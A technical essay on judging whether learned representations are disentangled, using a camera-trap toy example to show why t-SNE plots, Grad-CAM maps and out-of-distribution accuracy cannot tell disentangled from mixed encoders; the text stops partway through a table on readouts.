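# How to tell whether a learned representation is disentangled: visual evidence, out-of-distribution accuracy and explicit metrics

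## What it means for a representation to be disentangled

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a model computes from an input, such as a photograph, and uses in place of that input. Researchers call a representation disentangled when separate parts of it carry separate causes of variation in the data, such as the object in one part and the lighting or season in another. Part of the appeal is practical, because users of a model that separates an animal from the weather can hope to ignore the weather when they only need the animal. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the metrics, list better predictions, needing less data and easier interpretation among the advantages that the literature claims. However, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled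 Representations*, could not confirm the claim about data in a very large set of experiments.

Researchers do not all accept one definition of disentanglement. Some papers offer plots and heat maps as evidence of it, while others offer accuracy on data from a new setting or purpose-built metrics. To judge any of this evidence, readers need to be clear about what the paper claims.

### Factors, codes and readouts

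A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when it detects an animal's heat or movement. Ecologists use models to name the species in the pictures, and two pictures of the same species can differ in almost every pixel. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world changes in data, lists what varies between traps: illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequency of the animals. A single site also changes with the seasons. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 traps over time. BioCLIP 2, a model trained on a broad range of biological data, exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of them with no training on the site, and scored between 50% and 80% at another 162.

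Factors of variation are the properties of the world that vary across the pictures and shape them. Species is a content factor, because the task depends on it. Brightness and vegetation are environment factors, because they change with the setting and should not affect the answer. An environment is one such setting, such as a particular site in winter, and has its own distribution of pictures. Locatello and colleagues describe the usual model of how such data arise, in which values for the factors are sampled first and the picture is then generated from them. An encoder works in the opposite direction, from picture to representation. A code is one coordinate of the representation, though Carbonneau and colleagues use the word for the whole vector. A block is a group of codes meant to hold one kind of information.

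To find out what the codes contain, researchers freeze the encoder and train a readout, a separate predictor that takes the codes as input and estimates a factor. A readout used for measurement is called a probe. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the codes. A small neural network can also compute nonlinear functions of them, such as products. Gradient-boosted trees sum the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which splits the data at a threshold on one code at a time.

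How well the factors can be recovered from a representation depends a good deal on the readout. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) compares three representations: a noisy copy of the factors, the raw image, and a copy in which every code is a linear mix of all the factors. A linear readout does well on the noisy copy, though the noise limits accuracy however large the readout is. A linear readout does badly on the raw image, but a large enough readout does better there than on the noisy copy. A linear readout recovers the factors perfectly from the linear mix, even though the mix has a disentanglement score of zero, the worst possible.

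### Three encoders

As an example of that last case, suppose each picture depends on only two factors. The content factor *s* is the animal's body size, and the environment factor *e* is the brightness of the scene. Both follow a standard normal distribution (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1), and they are independent, so large animals appear as often in bright scenes as in dark ones. The task is to decide whether the animal is larger than average, so the label is the sign of *s*. Every picture contains enough information to recover both factors exactly.

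Encoder A outputs (*s*, *e*). Encoder B outputs ((*s*+*e*)/√2, (*s*−*e*)/√2), which one could call "size plus brightness" and "size minus brightness". Encoder C outputs *s* alone.

B preserves all the information about *s* and *e*. The sum of its two codes divided by √2 is *s*, and their difference divided by √2 is *e*. A linear readout therefore predicts the label perfectly from A, B or C, so the encoders differ only when their codes are examined individually, not in task accuracy. Each of B's codes explains half the variance of *s* and half the variance of *e*, and the sign of one code alone predicts the label with 75% accuracy.

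| Encoder | Codes | What a single code explains | Label from all codes | *e* from all codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *s*, *e* | All of one factor, none of the other | 100% correct | Exact |
| B | (*s*+*e*)/√2, (*s*−*e*)/√2 | Half the variance of each factor | 100% correct | Exact |
| C | *s* | All of *s*, none of *e* | 100% correct | No better than guessing |

The example also shows a reason to be careful with decision trees. The line separating large animals from small ones runs diagonally through B's codes, and trees that split on one code at a time have to approximate it with a staircase. On a small training set, they will probably do worse on B than on A, although both hold the same information.

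### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Three properties capture most of what people mean by "disentangled". In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) call a representation modular if each code carries information about at most one factor, compact if each factor is represented by one code or a few, and explicit if a readout can recover each factor accurately. They want that readout to be simple, for example linear. Eastwood and Williams independently reached nearly the same list and called the properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

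Encoder A is modular, compact and explicit. B is perfectly explicit, but it is neither modular nor compact, because both codes carry both factors. C is modular, and compact for *s*, but it is not explicit for *e*, because no readout of any size can recover *e*.

Researchers disagree about whether compactness belongs on the list. Take the direction an animal faces, as an angle from 0° to 360°. A single code would put 359° and 1° at opposite ends of the scale although they are almost the same direction, while a pair of codes holding the sine and cosine keeps similar directions close together. The pair is less compact but more useful. Ridgeway and Mozer add that forcing a network to find the most compact code can leave training stuck in a poor solution, and they count only modularity and explicitness as defining. Their argument seems right, and it applies to camera traps, where a species can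 hardly be described on one axis. The sensible unit there is a block of codes. One block should hold content and another the environment, however the information is divided among the codes within each block.

### Invariant, disentangled, identified

Papers often slide between three claims that A, B and C pull apart.

A representation is invariant when the environment does not affect it. *Unsupervised Invariant Risk Minimization* (Norman and Meir, 2025) formalizes this by requiring the features to follow the same distribution in every environment. Encoder C meets this requirement. If a new site is darker, the distribution of *e* shifts while C's output does not change. However, C achieves this by discarding brightness, so it has not separated anything. A's content block is invariant, but A as a whole is not, because one of its codes is brightness.

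The condition on distributions can also be too strict for real camera traps. *WILDS* notes that sites differ in how often each animal appears, so a code that held only species would still have a different distribution at each site. It would fail Norman and Meir's condition even though the encoder had no defect. A weaker condition is usually what one wants, namely that the code should not change with the environment when the animal is held fixed.

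A representation is disentangled when each code, or each block, carries only one factor or one kind of factor. It can still lose information about that factor. For example, an encoder that outputs (|*s*|, *e*) keeps size and brightness separate but loses the sign of *s*, so no readout can predict the label better than chance.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) defines identification relative to a class of harmless transformations. An encoder identifies the factors if its output equals the true factors after some transformation from that class. If the class contains only reordering and rescaling, A identifies *s* and *e* but B does not. If it contains every invertible linear map, both do. A paper can therefore correctly prove that its method "identifies the latent factors" even when the encoder mixes size with brightness in every code, so the reader has to check which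 class the theorem allows.

Joshi and colleagues use "disentangled" to mean "identified" under the stricter classes. Eastwood and colleagues prove that a representation identifies the factors, up to order and a separate invertible (possibly nonlinear) rescaling of each one, if it has as many codes as factors, perfect modularity, perfect compactness and exact recovery. The proof assumes that a code gets zero importance for a factor only when the readout does not use it. For blocks, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) calls a content block block-identified if it contains all the information about content and nothing else, which means that it is an invertible function of the true content factors. C meets this standard for *s*. The encoder with |*s*| does not contain all the information about *s*, and either code of B, taken as the content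 block, lacks some of that information and includes information about other factors.

Training runs can agree with one another without learning a disentangled representation. If ten runs all converge on encoder B, for example, they agree perfectly but are all entangled. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes consistency across runs from alignment with the unobserved truth.

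### Why the data cannot tell A from B

The codes of A and B mean different things but have the same distribution. The sum and difference of two independent normal variables are jointly normal, so B's codes are independent if their covariance is zero. Their covariance is (Var *s* − Var *e*)/2 = 0, and each has mean 0 and variance (1+1)/2 = 1. B therefore outputs two independent standard normal codes, as A does. A scatter plot of the codes for ten thousand pictures would show the same round cloud for either encoder.

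In a second possible world, the factors are independent standard normal variables *u* and *v*, and each picture is the one the original world would have made from *s* = (*u*+*v*)/√2 and *e* = (*u*−*v*)/√2. This world produces the same pictures at the same rates, but there B is the disentangled encoder, because it outputs *u* and *v*, and A is the entangled one. Someone who has only the pictures, however many, cannot tell which world they came from.

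Locatello and colleagues turned this into a general theorem. For any two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many one-to-one functions map the factors to new variables that have exactly the same distribution, but where each new variable depends on every old factor almost everywhere. Any encoder that is disentangled with respect to the old factors is therefore completely entangled under an equivalent account of the same data that uses the new variables.

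The proof first transforms each factor by its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then by the inverse of the normal one, which makes it standard normal. It then multiplies the resulting vector by a rotation or reflection matrix with no zero entries. This leaves the distribution unchanged, but each new coordinate mixes all the old ones. Finally, it undoes the earlier transformations. Encoder B is the two-factor case where the factors are normal from the start, so only the matrix step is needed. Converting the factors to normal ones first means the result also covers factors whose distribution changes under rotation, such as uniform ones.

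*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinite data. Locatello and colleagues note that this does not mean unsupervised methods must fail on every real data set, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen method favours. However, when they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets, random seeds and settings mattered more than the method, and they saw no way to pick out the good models without labels.

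Choosing between A and B requires information beyond the pictures. One source is a label for the sign of *s*, which depends only on the sum of B's codes and so reveals the direction of *s*. Another is a second environment. If brightness is one unit lower on average at a new site, only one of A's codes shifts, while both of B's shift by about 0.7 in opposite directions. An analyst can then prefer A, but only by assuming that a single factor changed, which the pictures do not show.

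Another approach is to make assumptions about the factors themselves. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, review the classical result that independent non-normal factors can be recovered from a linear mix, up to order and scale, and that two normal factors are enough to prevent this. If *s* and *e* were uniform, A's codes would fill a square and B's a diamond, so the two could easily be told apart. This result requires linear mixing, which is rare in images, and researchers have recently looked for milder conditions. For example, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, prove that blocks of factors can be recovered under conditions on how the factors act on the observation, even if the factors are not statistically independent. These results identify when competing representations can be told apart,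 but they do not contradict the theorem.

### What a measurement must do

The equality of the two clouds limits measurement as much as learning, because any score computed from the codes alone, such as a test of whether they are independent of one another, must be the same for A and B. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, observe that informative and independent codes need not match any concept a person would recognise, and B's codes are an example. Telling A from B therefore requires comparing the codes with recorded values of the factors or with pictures in which a known factor has changed.

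Given such information, it should score A high and B low. Carbonneau and colleagues say a metric should give a perfect score to a perfectly disentangled representation and the minimum score to one that is fully entangled or completely random. The random case needs a separate test with a null encoder, whose output is unrelated to the picture, because a metric that gives points to noise will inflate all other scores too.

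C is harder to score because it needs more than one number. Its only code carries only one factor, so its modularity score would be perfect even though *e* is lost. Ridgeway and Mozer report explicitness alongside modularity because modularity does not measure whether every factor is well represented. For C, explicitness has to be reported separately for each factor, to show that *s* is fully recoverable and *e* is at chance. Whether the loss of *e* matters depends on the use. A ranger who wants to know which animals are large doesn't need the brightness, but Norman and Meir need a block that holds the brightness because they want to reconstruct a picture or move it into another environment.

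## What t-SNE plots and Grad-CAM maps can and cannot show

Many papers that claim disentanglement support the claim with t-SNE plots and Grad-CAM maps but don't measure the representation against known factors. A t-SNE plot draws each input as a dot and places inputs with similar representations close together. Authors colour the dots by class or by environment. A Grad-CAM map is a heat map over an image that shows which regions contributed to a model's output. Both are common in research on domain generalization, where a model learns from several environments (called domains) and then has to work in a new one.

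### How papers use the pictures

*Towards Domain-Specific Features Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses both t-SNE plots and Grad-CAM maps. Its method, CDDG, trains two encoders on the same images. A class extractor feeds an object classifier, and a domain extractor feeds a domain classifier. Another term in the training objective pulls together features that share a label and pushes apart the rest, including the class and domain features of the same image. One of the test sets is PACS, which has 9,991 images in seven categories and four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.

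For PACS, Chen and colleagues show t-SNE plots of a baseline network, the class extractor and the domain extractor, each coloured once by class and once by domain. The class features form groups when coloured by class but not by domain, and the domain features form groups when coloured by domain but not by class. From these plots alone, they conclude that the domain extractor has "no ability" to classify classes and that the class extractor has none to classify domains. They also show Grad-CAM maps for pictures of dogs. The class extractor's maps centre on the face, while the domain extractor's cover a broader region and highlight edge lines in the cartoons and sketches. In the abstract, they write that the visualizations "confirm the potential of our method in achieving effective feature disentanglement".

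Recent papers still use t-SNE plots and Grad-CAM maps as evidence of disentanglement. *Generalized Synthetic Image Detection with Enhanced RGB-Noise Representation Learning* (2026), which presents a detector of artificial images, uses t-SNE "to evaluate feature disentanglement". Its plot shows real photographs and the output of two families of image generator in three separate groups, and the paper treats this separation as proof that the training strategy works. *DUDE* (2025), an image-retrieval method, attributes the mixing of clip art and sketches in its plot partly to disentanglement. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses Grad-CAM instead. Its maps highlight eyes, mouths and moustaches for domain-invariant features and the background for domain-specific features, and the paper concludes that the method "successfully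 disentangles the visual representation". Other papers draw a weaker conclusion from t-SNE plots. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), for example, claims only better alignment between domains.

### How t-SNE makes a plot

Suppose a researcher has representations of a few thousand camera-trap pictures, each a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) describes how t-SNE turns such points into dots on a page.

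It starts by giving each picture *i* a probability of having each other picture *j* as its neighbour. The probability falls with the distance *d* between their representations:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*(*i*,*j*)² / 2σ(*i*)²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*(*i*,*k*)² / 2σ(*i*)²)

The sum in the denominator runs over all pictures except *i* and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If σ(*i*) is 1 and the three other pictures are at distances 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are about 81%, 18% and 1%.

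The width σ(*i*) controls how quickly the probability falls. Users set it indirectly by choosing the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. For each point, the algorithm finds the width that makes the entropy of the point's probabilities, in bits, equal to the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. A point that divides its probability equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30, while the point with 81%, 18% and 1% has a perplexity of about 1.7. The algorithm then averages *p*(*j*|*i*) and *p*(*i*|*j*) and rescales the result to get one affinity *p*(*i*,*j*) for each pair.

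t-SNE also assigns each pair of dots in the plot an affinity, *q*(*i*,*j*), proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance between the dots). This function has a heavier tail than the bell curve, so moderately distant points have room to spread out.

Finally, the algorithm moves the dots step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities, Σ *p*(*i*,*j*) log(*p*(*i*,*j*)/*q*(*i*,*j*)). This divergence penalises separating points that are close in the original space much more than it penalises placing distant points together. The algorithm usually stops at a local minimum, an arrangement that no small movement can improve, so a different starting arrangement can lead to a different plot. The algorithm doesn't use class or domain labels, which are added as colours afterwards.

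### The plot keeps neighbourhoods and loses the codes

t-SNE takes nothing from the representation except distances, and encoders A and B have the same distances. If two pictures differ by Δ*s* in body size and Δ*e* in brightness, their squared distance under B is (Δ*s*+Δ*e*)²/2 + (Δ*s*−Δ*e*)²/2, which equals Δ*s*² + Δ*e*², their squared distance under A. The affinities are therefore the same, and from the same starting arrangement the algorithm produces the same plot, dot for dot. Colour doesn't help, since each dot stands for the same picture in both plots. The argument holds for any rotation of any representation, so a disentangled encoder can share its plot with one that mixes every factor into every code.

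Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by plotting the two extractors separately. Their claim concerns whole blocks, so mixing codes within the class block would not undermine it. However, two of the patterns they report, class features grouping by class and domain features grouping by domain, are what the extractors were trained to produce. These patterns show that training succeeded, which the accuracy of the two classifiers would show more precisely. The evidence for separation has to come from the plots with swapped colours, where class features are coloured by domain and domain features by class. The reader sees no groups in these plots and infers that the features contain no information about the label used for colouring.

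That inference can fail badly. Suppose a class extractor has 51 codes. Fifty are independent standard normal variables unrelated to the site, and the last is +0.5 at one site and −0.5 at another. The sign of the last code always identifies the site. But the squared distance between two pictures averages 100 within a site and 101 across sites, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. The site therefore has almost no influence on which pictures are neighbours, and a t-SNE plot would show the two colours thoroughly mixed. A class extractor like this could have produced Chen and colleagues' mixed plot, and only a test such as a probe for the domain could rule that out.

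Something similar happens with real models. *iGAiVA* (2024), a text classification study that includes IT help desk tickets, reports a case where the model must have learned useful features that the t-SNE plot did not capture.

Plots can also hide large differences in overall quality. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) lists 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP, a related method, to check that a neural network has extracted the right features. As a counterexample, it shows plots of four networks trained on handwritten digits, three with accuracy above 90% and one with about 70%. In an informal test, colleagues in the department picked out the bad network about half the time, which is better than the 25% expected from guessing. But a 20-point gap in accuracy should be easy to spot if these plots are to serve as evidence of quality.

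### Clusters can look stronger than they are

Clear groups in a plot are also hard to interpret, because adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the probabilities t-SNE uses. In the formula for *p*(*j*|*i*), adding a constant *C* multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−*C*/2σ(*i*)²), and the factor cancels. For the picture whose neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 3, adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives new distances of about 31.64, 31.69 and 31.76. The farthest neighbour is now only 0.4% farther away than the nearest, instead of three times as far, yet the probabilities are still 81%, 18% and 1%.

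Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove that one cannot tell from a t-SNE plot how strongly the original data cluster. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for clusters that are barely separated. They prove that any data set with clusters has an "impostor" with the same possible t-SNE plots and a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes. They built such an impostor for a set of 2,638 single-cell measurements, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

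In a second result, they started from 200 points that were all equally far apart and so had no clusters. They changed the squared distances by at most about 1% and got strikingly different plots. This matters for neural networks because points in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly equidistant. The "substantial margin" that *Generalized Synthetic Image Detection with Enhanced RGB-Noise Representation Learning* reports between real and artificial images therefore describes only the plot, and the margin in the features could be large or tiny.

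t-SNE can also hide strong clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. They then added one point at the mean of the data. In so many dimensions, this point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. They placed the point adversarially, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often this happens by accident, but it shows that a plot without clusters can come from data that has them.

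Another of their theorems limits how far any t-SNE plot can place an outlier from the other points, however extreme it was in the data. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the honest ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance, mostly separated the two groups. A few pictures from an unusual new site might similarly land among the training pictures, and a reader would mistake this for successful alignment.

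However, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, list finding outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE. They cite a user study in which people found outliers better with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. The study may have involved milder outliers than those in Bergam and colleagues' theorem. In any case, a PCA plot takes little effort to add, and a cautious author would include both t-SNE and PCA plots.

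The exaggeration is limited because an impostor data set keeps the order of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbour as in the original. Bergam and colleagues add that ignoring a common constant may be useful because it lets t-SNE filter out high-dimensional noise, which adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Switching to UMAP does not solve the problem, since in their preliminary tests the UMAP plots of the impostor and the original also looked much alike.

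### Settings, and the habit of leaving them out

The perplexity, the starting arrangement and the random seed can all change a t-SNE plot. A low perplexity makes each point depend on very few neighbours. In Bergam and colleagues' experiment, it also gives the single added point more influence. Chen and colleagues give neither a perplexity nor a seed when they describe their plots.

Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the design of interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them, and nearly all the studies left out their settings. Across all projection methods, 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice. According to the review, t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but PCA and similar methods are better for judging how far apart labelled classes are, because t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate the distances. t-SNE can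 still show well how much classes mix. The review found that misuse was still common after widely read guides to the two methods appeared in 2016 and 2019.

These percentages come from visual analytics and may not carry over to domain generalization, but the task is the same. Researchers in both fields colour the dots by class and judge the gaps between classes.

Some authors take more care. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025), on medical images, reports sampling 6,000 points per label from both the training environment and the new one, and running t-SNE once on all of them together. The joint run is essential because separate runs have no common axes, so the positions of dots in one plot cannot be compared with those in another.

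### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of filters. The output of each filter is a channel, a coarse grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter responded at each position. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, give the definition. The user picks an output *y* to explain, such as the network's score for "dog", and a layer, usually the last convolutional one. Let *A*ₖ(*i*,*j*) be the value of channel *k* at position (*i*,*j*), and *N* the number of positions. Grad-CAM first computes one weight per channel, the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel's values:

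αₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*,*j*)

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

*M*(*i*,*j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*i*,*j*))

A channel gets a large weight if raising its values would raise the score. A ReLU then removes negative values, leaving only the regions that count in favour of the output. Software enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and overlays it in colour.

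### A place in the image is not a place in the representation

The Grad-CAM formula has no term for individual codes of the representation. It uses the gradient of the score with respect to the channels, which combines the contributions of all the codes. A linear readout recovers body size exactly from either A or B, so the two estimates are the same function of the image and have the same gradients. Grad-CAM therefore draws the same map for both and, like t-SNE, cannot distinguish A from B.

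Grad-CAM maps for two separate extractors, as in CDDG, show which parts of the image each extractor uses for its own task. Such figures seem to assume that if the class extractor's maps highlight the animal and the domain extractor's maps highlight the background, the two extractors must have divided the information between them. This would be reasonable if every environment factor had its own region of the image.

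Many domain cues appear on the object as well as in the background. Evening light falls on a deer and the grass around it, and a season can change an animal's coat along with the leaves. In PACS, a sketch of a dog has the same drawing style throughout, including the dog's face. A class extractor whose Grad-CAM map covers only the face can therefore still encode that style. The map would look the same whether the extractor used the shape of the muzzle, the pencil strokes or both. Chen and colleagues describe their domain extractor as concerned with the edge lines of cartoons and sketches, and some of those lines presumably outline the dog.

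A reader can also make the opposite mistake and infer leakage because the maps of a content block and an environment block overlap on the animal. Two perfectly separated blocks could both need those pixels, one for the species and the other for the brightness. Background regions are also ambiguous. A reed bed may indicate the site, but it may also help to identify a water bird, and the map doesn't show which of these the network used it for.

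### Tests of the maps

A more basic question is whether the map marks the regions the network used. In 2018, Adebayo and others published sanity checks that test whether a map changes when the network's weights or training labels are randomized. If it doesn't change, the map does not depend on what the network learned. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes these checks, while some similar methods fail. Passing shows that the map depends on the network, which is necessary for an explanation but far from sufficient.

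Because Grad-CAM averages gradients across positions, it can highlight a region that had no effect on the score. For example, if a channel has the value 2 at the top of an image and 4 at the bottom, and the score equals the top value alone, the gradients are 1 and 0. The channel's weight is their average, 0.5, so the map shows 1 at the top and 2 at the bottom, even though the bottom had no effect.

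*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes to fix this by multiplying each value by its own gradient before adding up the channels. *Through the Static* (2025) writes the resulting map as Σₖ (∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ) ⊙ *A*ₖ, where ⊙ means multiplication position by position. In the example, this gives 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom. The HiResCAM paper proves that its maps reflect the locations used by any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, a guarantee that Grad-CAM lacks. In its experiments, Grad-CAM's maps were often "bigger and rounder" than HiResCAM's. In one image, Grad-CAM's map suggested that the network had recognized a potted plant from the plant alone, but the network had also used other parts of the picture.

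Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM highlights parts of an image that a network cannot use. They took VGG16, a standard image network, removed its last pooling step and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lower 9 of the 14 rows of its final grid to the rest of the network. The upper rows still received some information from further down the image, because each grid position draws on a wide patch, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still learned well, with the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of the ImageNet validation images. The researchers then made composite images with one object in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable part. Grad-CAM and related methods highlighted large areas of the unusable part. The researchers also prove that, for a simpler network with random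 weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not blank, even in the half that the network cannot use.

How much this matters depends on the network. In networks that average each channel over all positions and then apply a single linear layer, such as the standard ResNet-50, each channel's gradient is the same at every position. Averaging the gradient therefore loses nothing, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as HiResCAM up to scale. Chen and colleagues used ResNet-50 for both extractors, so their maps probably don't have this problem if they computed them at the last convolutional layer. Even a perfectly faithful map would still show content and style overlapping on the dog's face.

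In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people discover that a model relies on something irrelevant. They tested four methods that assign importance to pixels, though not Grad-CAM, and two methods of other kinds. The tasks were reading hand X-rays, reading knee X-rays and naming dog breeds. In the training images of a single class, they planted a signal, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model depended on a signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as spurious if it moved more than 85% of those images to the class whose training images had contained the signal, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

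The pixel methods detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and had images that contained them. They did worse on the blur, which is the closest of the three to an environment factor such as haze or poor focus. When the signal was unknown, none of the methods reliably separated spurious models from normal ones. The pixel methods also falsely suggested that a normal model depended on a signal it did not use.

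The researchers then asked 200 people to use explanations to decide whether they would recommend a model for use. No explanation method was effective for participants who had not been warned about possible spurious signals, and only a method that tests for a named concept helped those who had been warned, and only when the signal was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, compares explanation methods in a different way and argues that some may detect unknown signals. Even then, a reader would need to know which method works for which signal, and papers on domain generalization rarely provide that information with their heat maps.

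### Which pictures end up in the paper

Authors choose which pictures to print. If a class extractor's map falls on the animal in only half of 1,000 test images, an author can still fill a figure with four good examples. Readers who see only that figure cannot distinguish this extractor from one that succeeds every time. Chen and colleagues' maps all show dogs, one of seven categories in PACS, and their comments on the figure do not explain how they chose the images.

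With t-SNE, an author can also try several seeds and perplexities and print the clearest plot, without meaning to mislead anyone. Jeon, Park and colleagues found that researchers justify choosing t-SNE or UMAP partly by its visually distinct clusters, and they cite earlier work that found clear separation to be a key factor in which projections people prefer. This preference favours the plots that exaggerate separation most. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that researchers often use projections to confirm claims as well as to explore data, and warns of bias and spurious interpretations.

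To make the pictures representative, authors could choose the images for Grad-CAM at random and show a few dozen maps, including failures. For t-SNE, they could fix the settings before seeing any plots and show the results from several seeds. But even a representative sample of maps wouldn't show which code holds which factor.

### Failures that the pictures can reveal

t-SNE plots and Grad-CAM maps are easy to produce, and both can expose serious faults. Some theory supports t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed the early phase of the algorithm and proved that the points of a well-separated cluster draw together. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) pointed out that this result still allowed different clusters to collapse into one another. According to Bergam and colleagues, the 2018 analysis ruled out such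 a collapse for a broad class of well-separated clusters. So if strong, compact clusters exist, t-SNE will usually show them.

t-SNE also works without labels, so when thousands of dots group by environment, the representation must carry information about the environment, however weak the separation behind the groups. Visible groups in a supposedly invariant block are therefore good evidence against the claim, whereas mixed colours are poor evidence for it. Authors already use plots to criticize baselines in this way. *See Through the Noise* (2026), on estimating where a person is looking, shows that a baseline's features group mainly by head pose instead of gaze direction. In *JMT-YOLO* (2026), an object detector trained in one environment gives clearly separate features for a second one.

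With camera traps, a block that holds only species can still group by site in a plot, because sites differ in their mix of animals. Researchers can check for this by plotting one species at a time. If classes merge in a plot of the content block, this suggests that the encoder has lost content, but a readout may still tell the classes apart.

Grad-CAM is most useful when the feature suspected of misleading the model occupies a distinct region of the image. If the map highlights a date stamp, a fence post or a hospital tag, the researcher can cover that region and check whether the output changes. *CAMO* (2025), a classifier of posts about disasters, uses maps to suggest that a rival method often relies on the background. Covering the background would test this. The same test does not work for dusk or winter, because there is no distinct region to cover.

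## Why out-of-distribution accuracy does not reveal how a representation is organised

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is a model's accuracy on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Like covering part of an image and watching the output, measuring OOD accuracy tests what a model does, not what its codes hold. Research on domain generalization relies on this measure, and a paper that reports high OOD accuracy may conclude that the representation separates content from environment. The reasoning is that a model that relies on the weather to identify an animal should fail when the weather changes.

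Out-of-distribution accuracy depends on the encoder, the readout and the choice of new environment, so a good result can come from any of them.

### Three encoders at a brighter site

Suppose ecologists put a camera at a site where the brightness, *e*, has a mean of 3 instead of 0. Its standard deviation is still 1, and the animals are the same sizes as before.

Encoder A outputs (*s*, *e*) and encoder C outputs only *s*, so for both, a readout that takes the sign of the first code is right every time. Encoder B outputs (*s*+*e*)/√2 and (*s*−*e*)/√2. At the new site, the means of these two codes move from 0 to about 2.12 and −2.12. But adding the codes cancels the brightness *e* and leaves √2 *s*, so the sign of the sum is also right every time. For example, for an animal with *s* = 0.4 in a scene with *e* = 3.2, B outputs about 2.55 and −1.98, which sum to 0.57, or √2 times 0.4.

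All three encoders therefore reach 100% at the new site, although only A keeps both factors and separates them. Testing at more sites wouldn't help, because the cancellation in B works at any brightness. The right readout for B doesn't have to be known in advance, because a least-squares fit of *s* to the two codes on pictures from the original sites gives them equal weights.

But accuracy depends heavily on the readout. Predicting the label from the sign of B's first code alone gives 75% accuracy at the original sites and about 52% at the new one, where nearly every scene is bright enough to make *s*+*e* positive. The same encoder gives 100% with one readout and about 52% with the other, so neither figure measures how it is organised.

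### A readout can ignore what the encoder kept

In the example so far, using brightness would not improve a readout, because the codes give the size exactly. Real encoders are noisier, so suppose the first code is *s* plus independent standard normal noise, and the second is still *e*. Each code still responds to only one factor. Suppose also that size and brightness have a correlation of 0.8 at the training sites, perhaps because larger animals graze in open fields.

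The best linear readout at the training sites gives the brightness code more weight (0.59) than the size code (0.26) because brightness predicts size better at those sites. The table compares this readout with one that uses only the size code, at sites where the correlation between size and brightness differs but the means and variances stay the same.

| Correlation of size and brightness at the test site | Readout fitted at the training sites | Readout using the size code only |
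|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 75% |
| 0.8 (as in training) | 83% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 62% | 75% |
| −0.8 | 36% | 75% |

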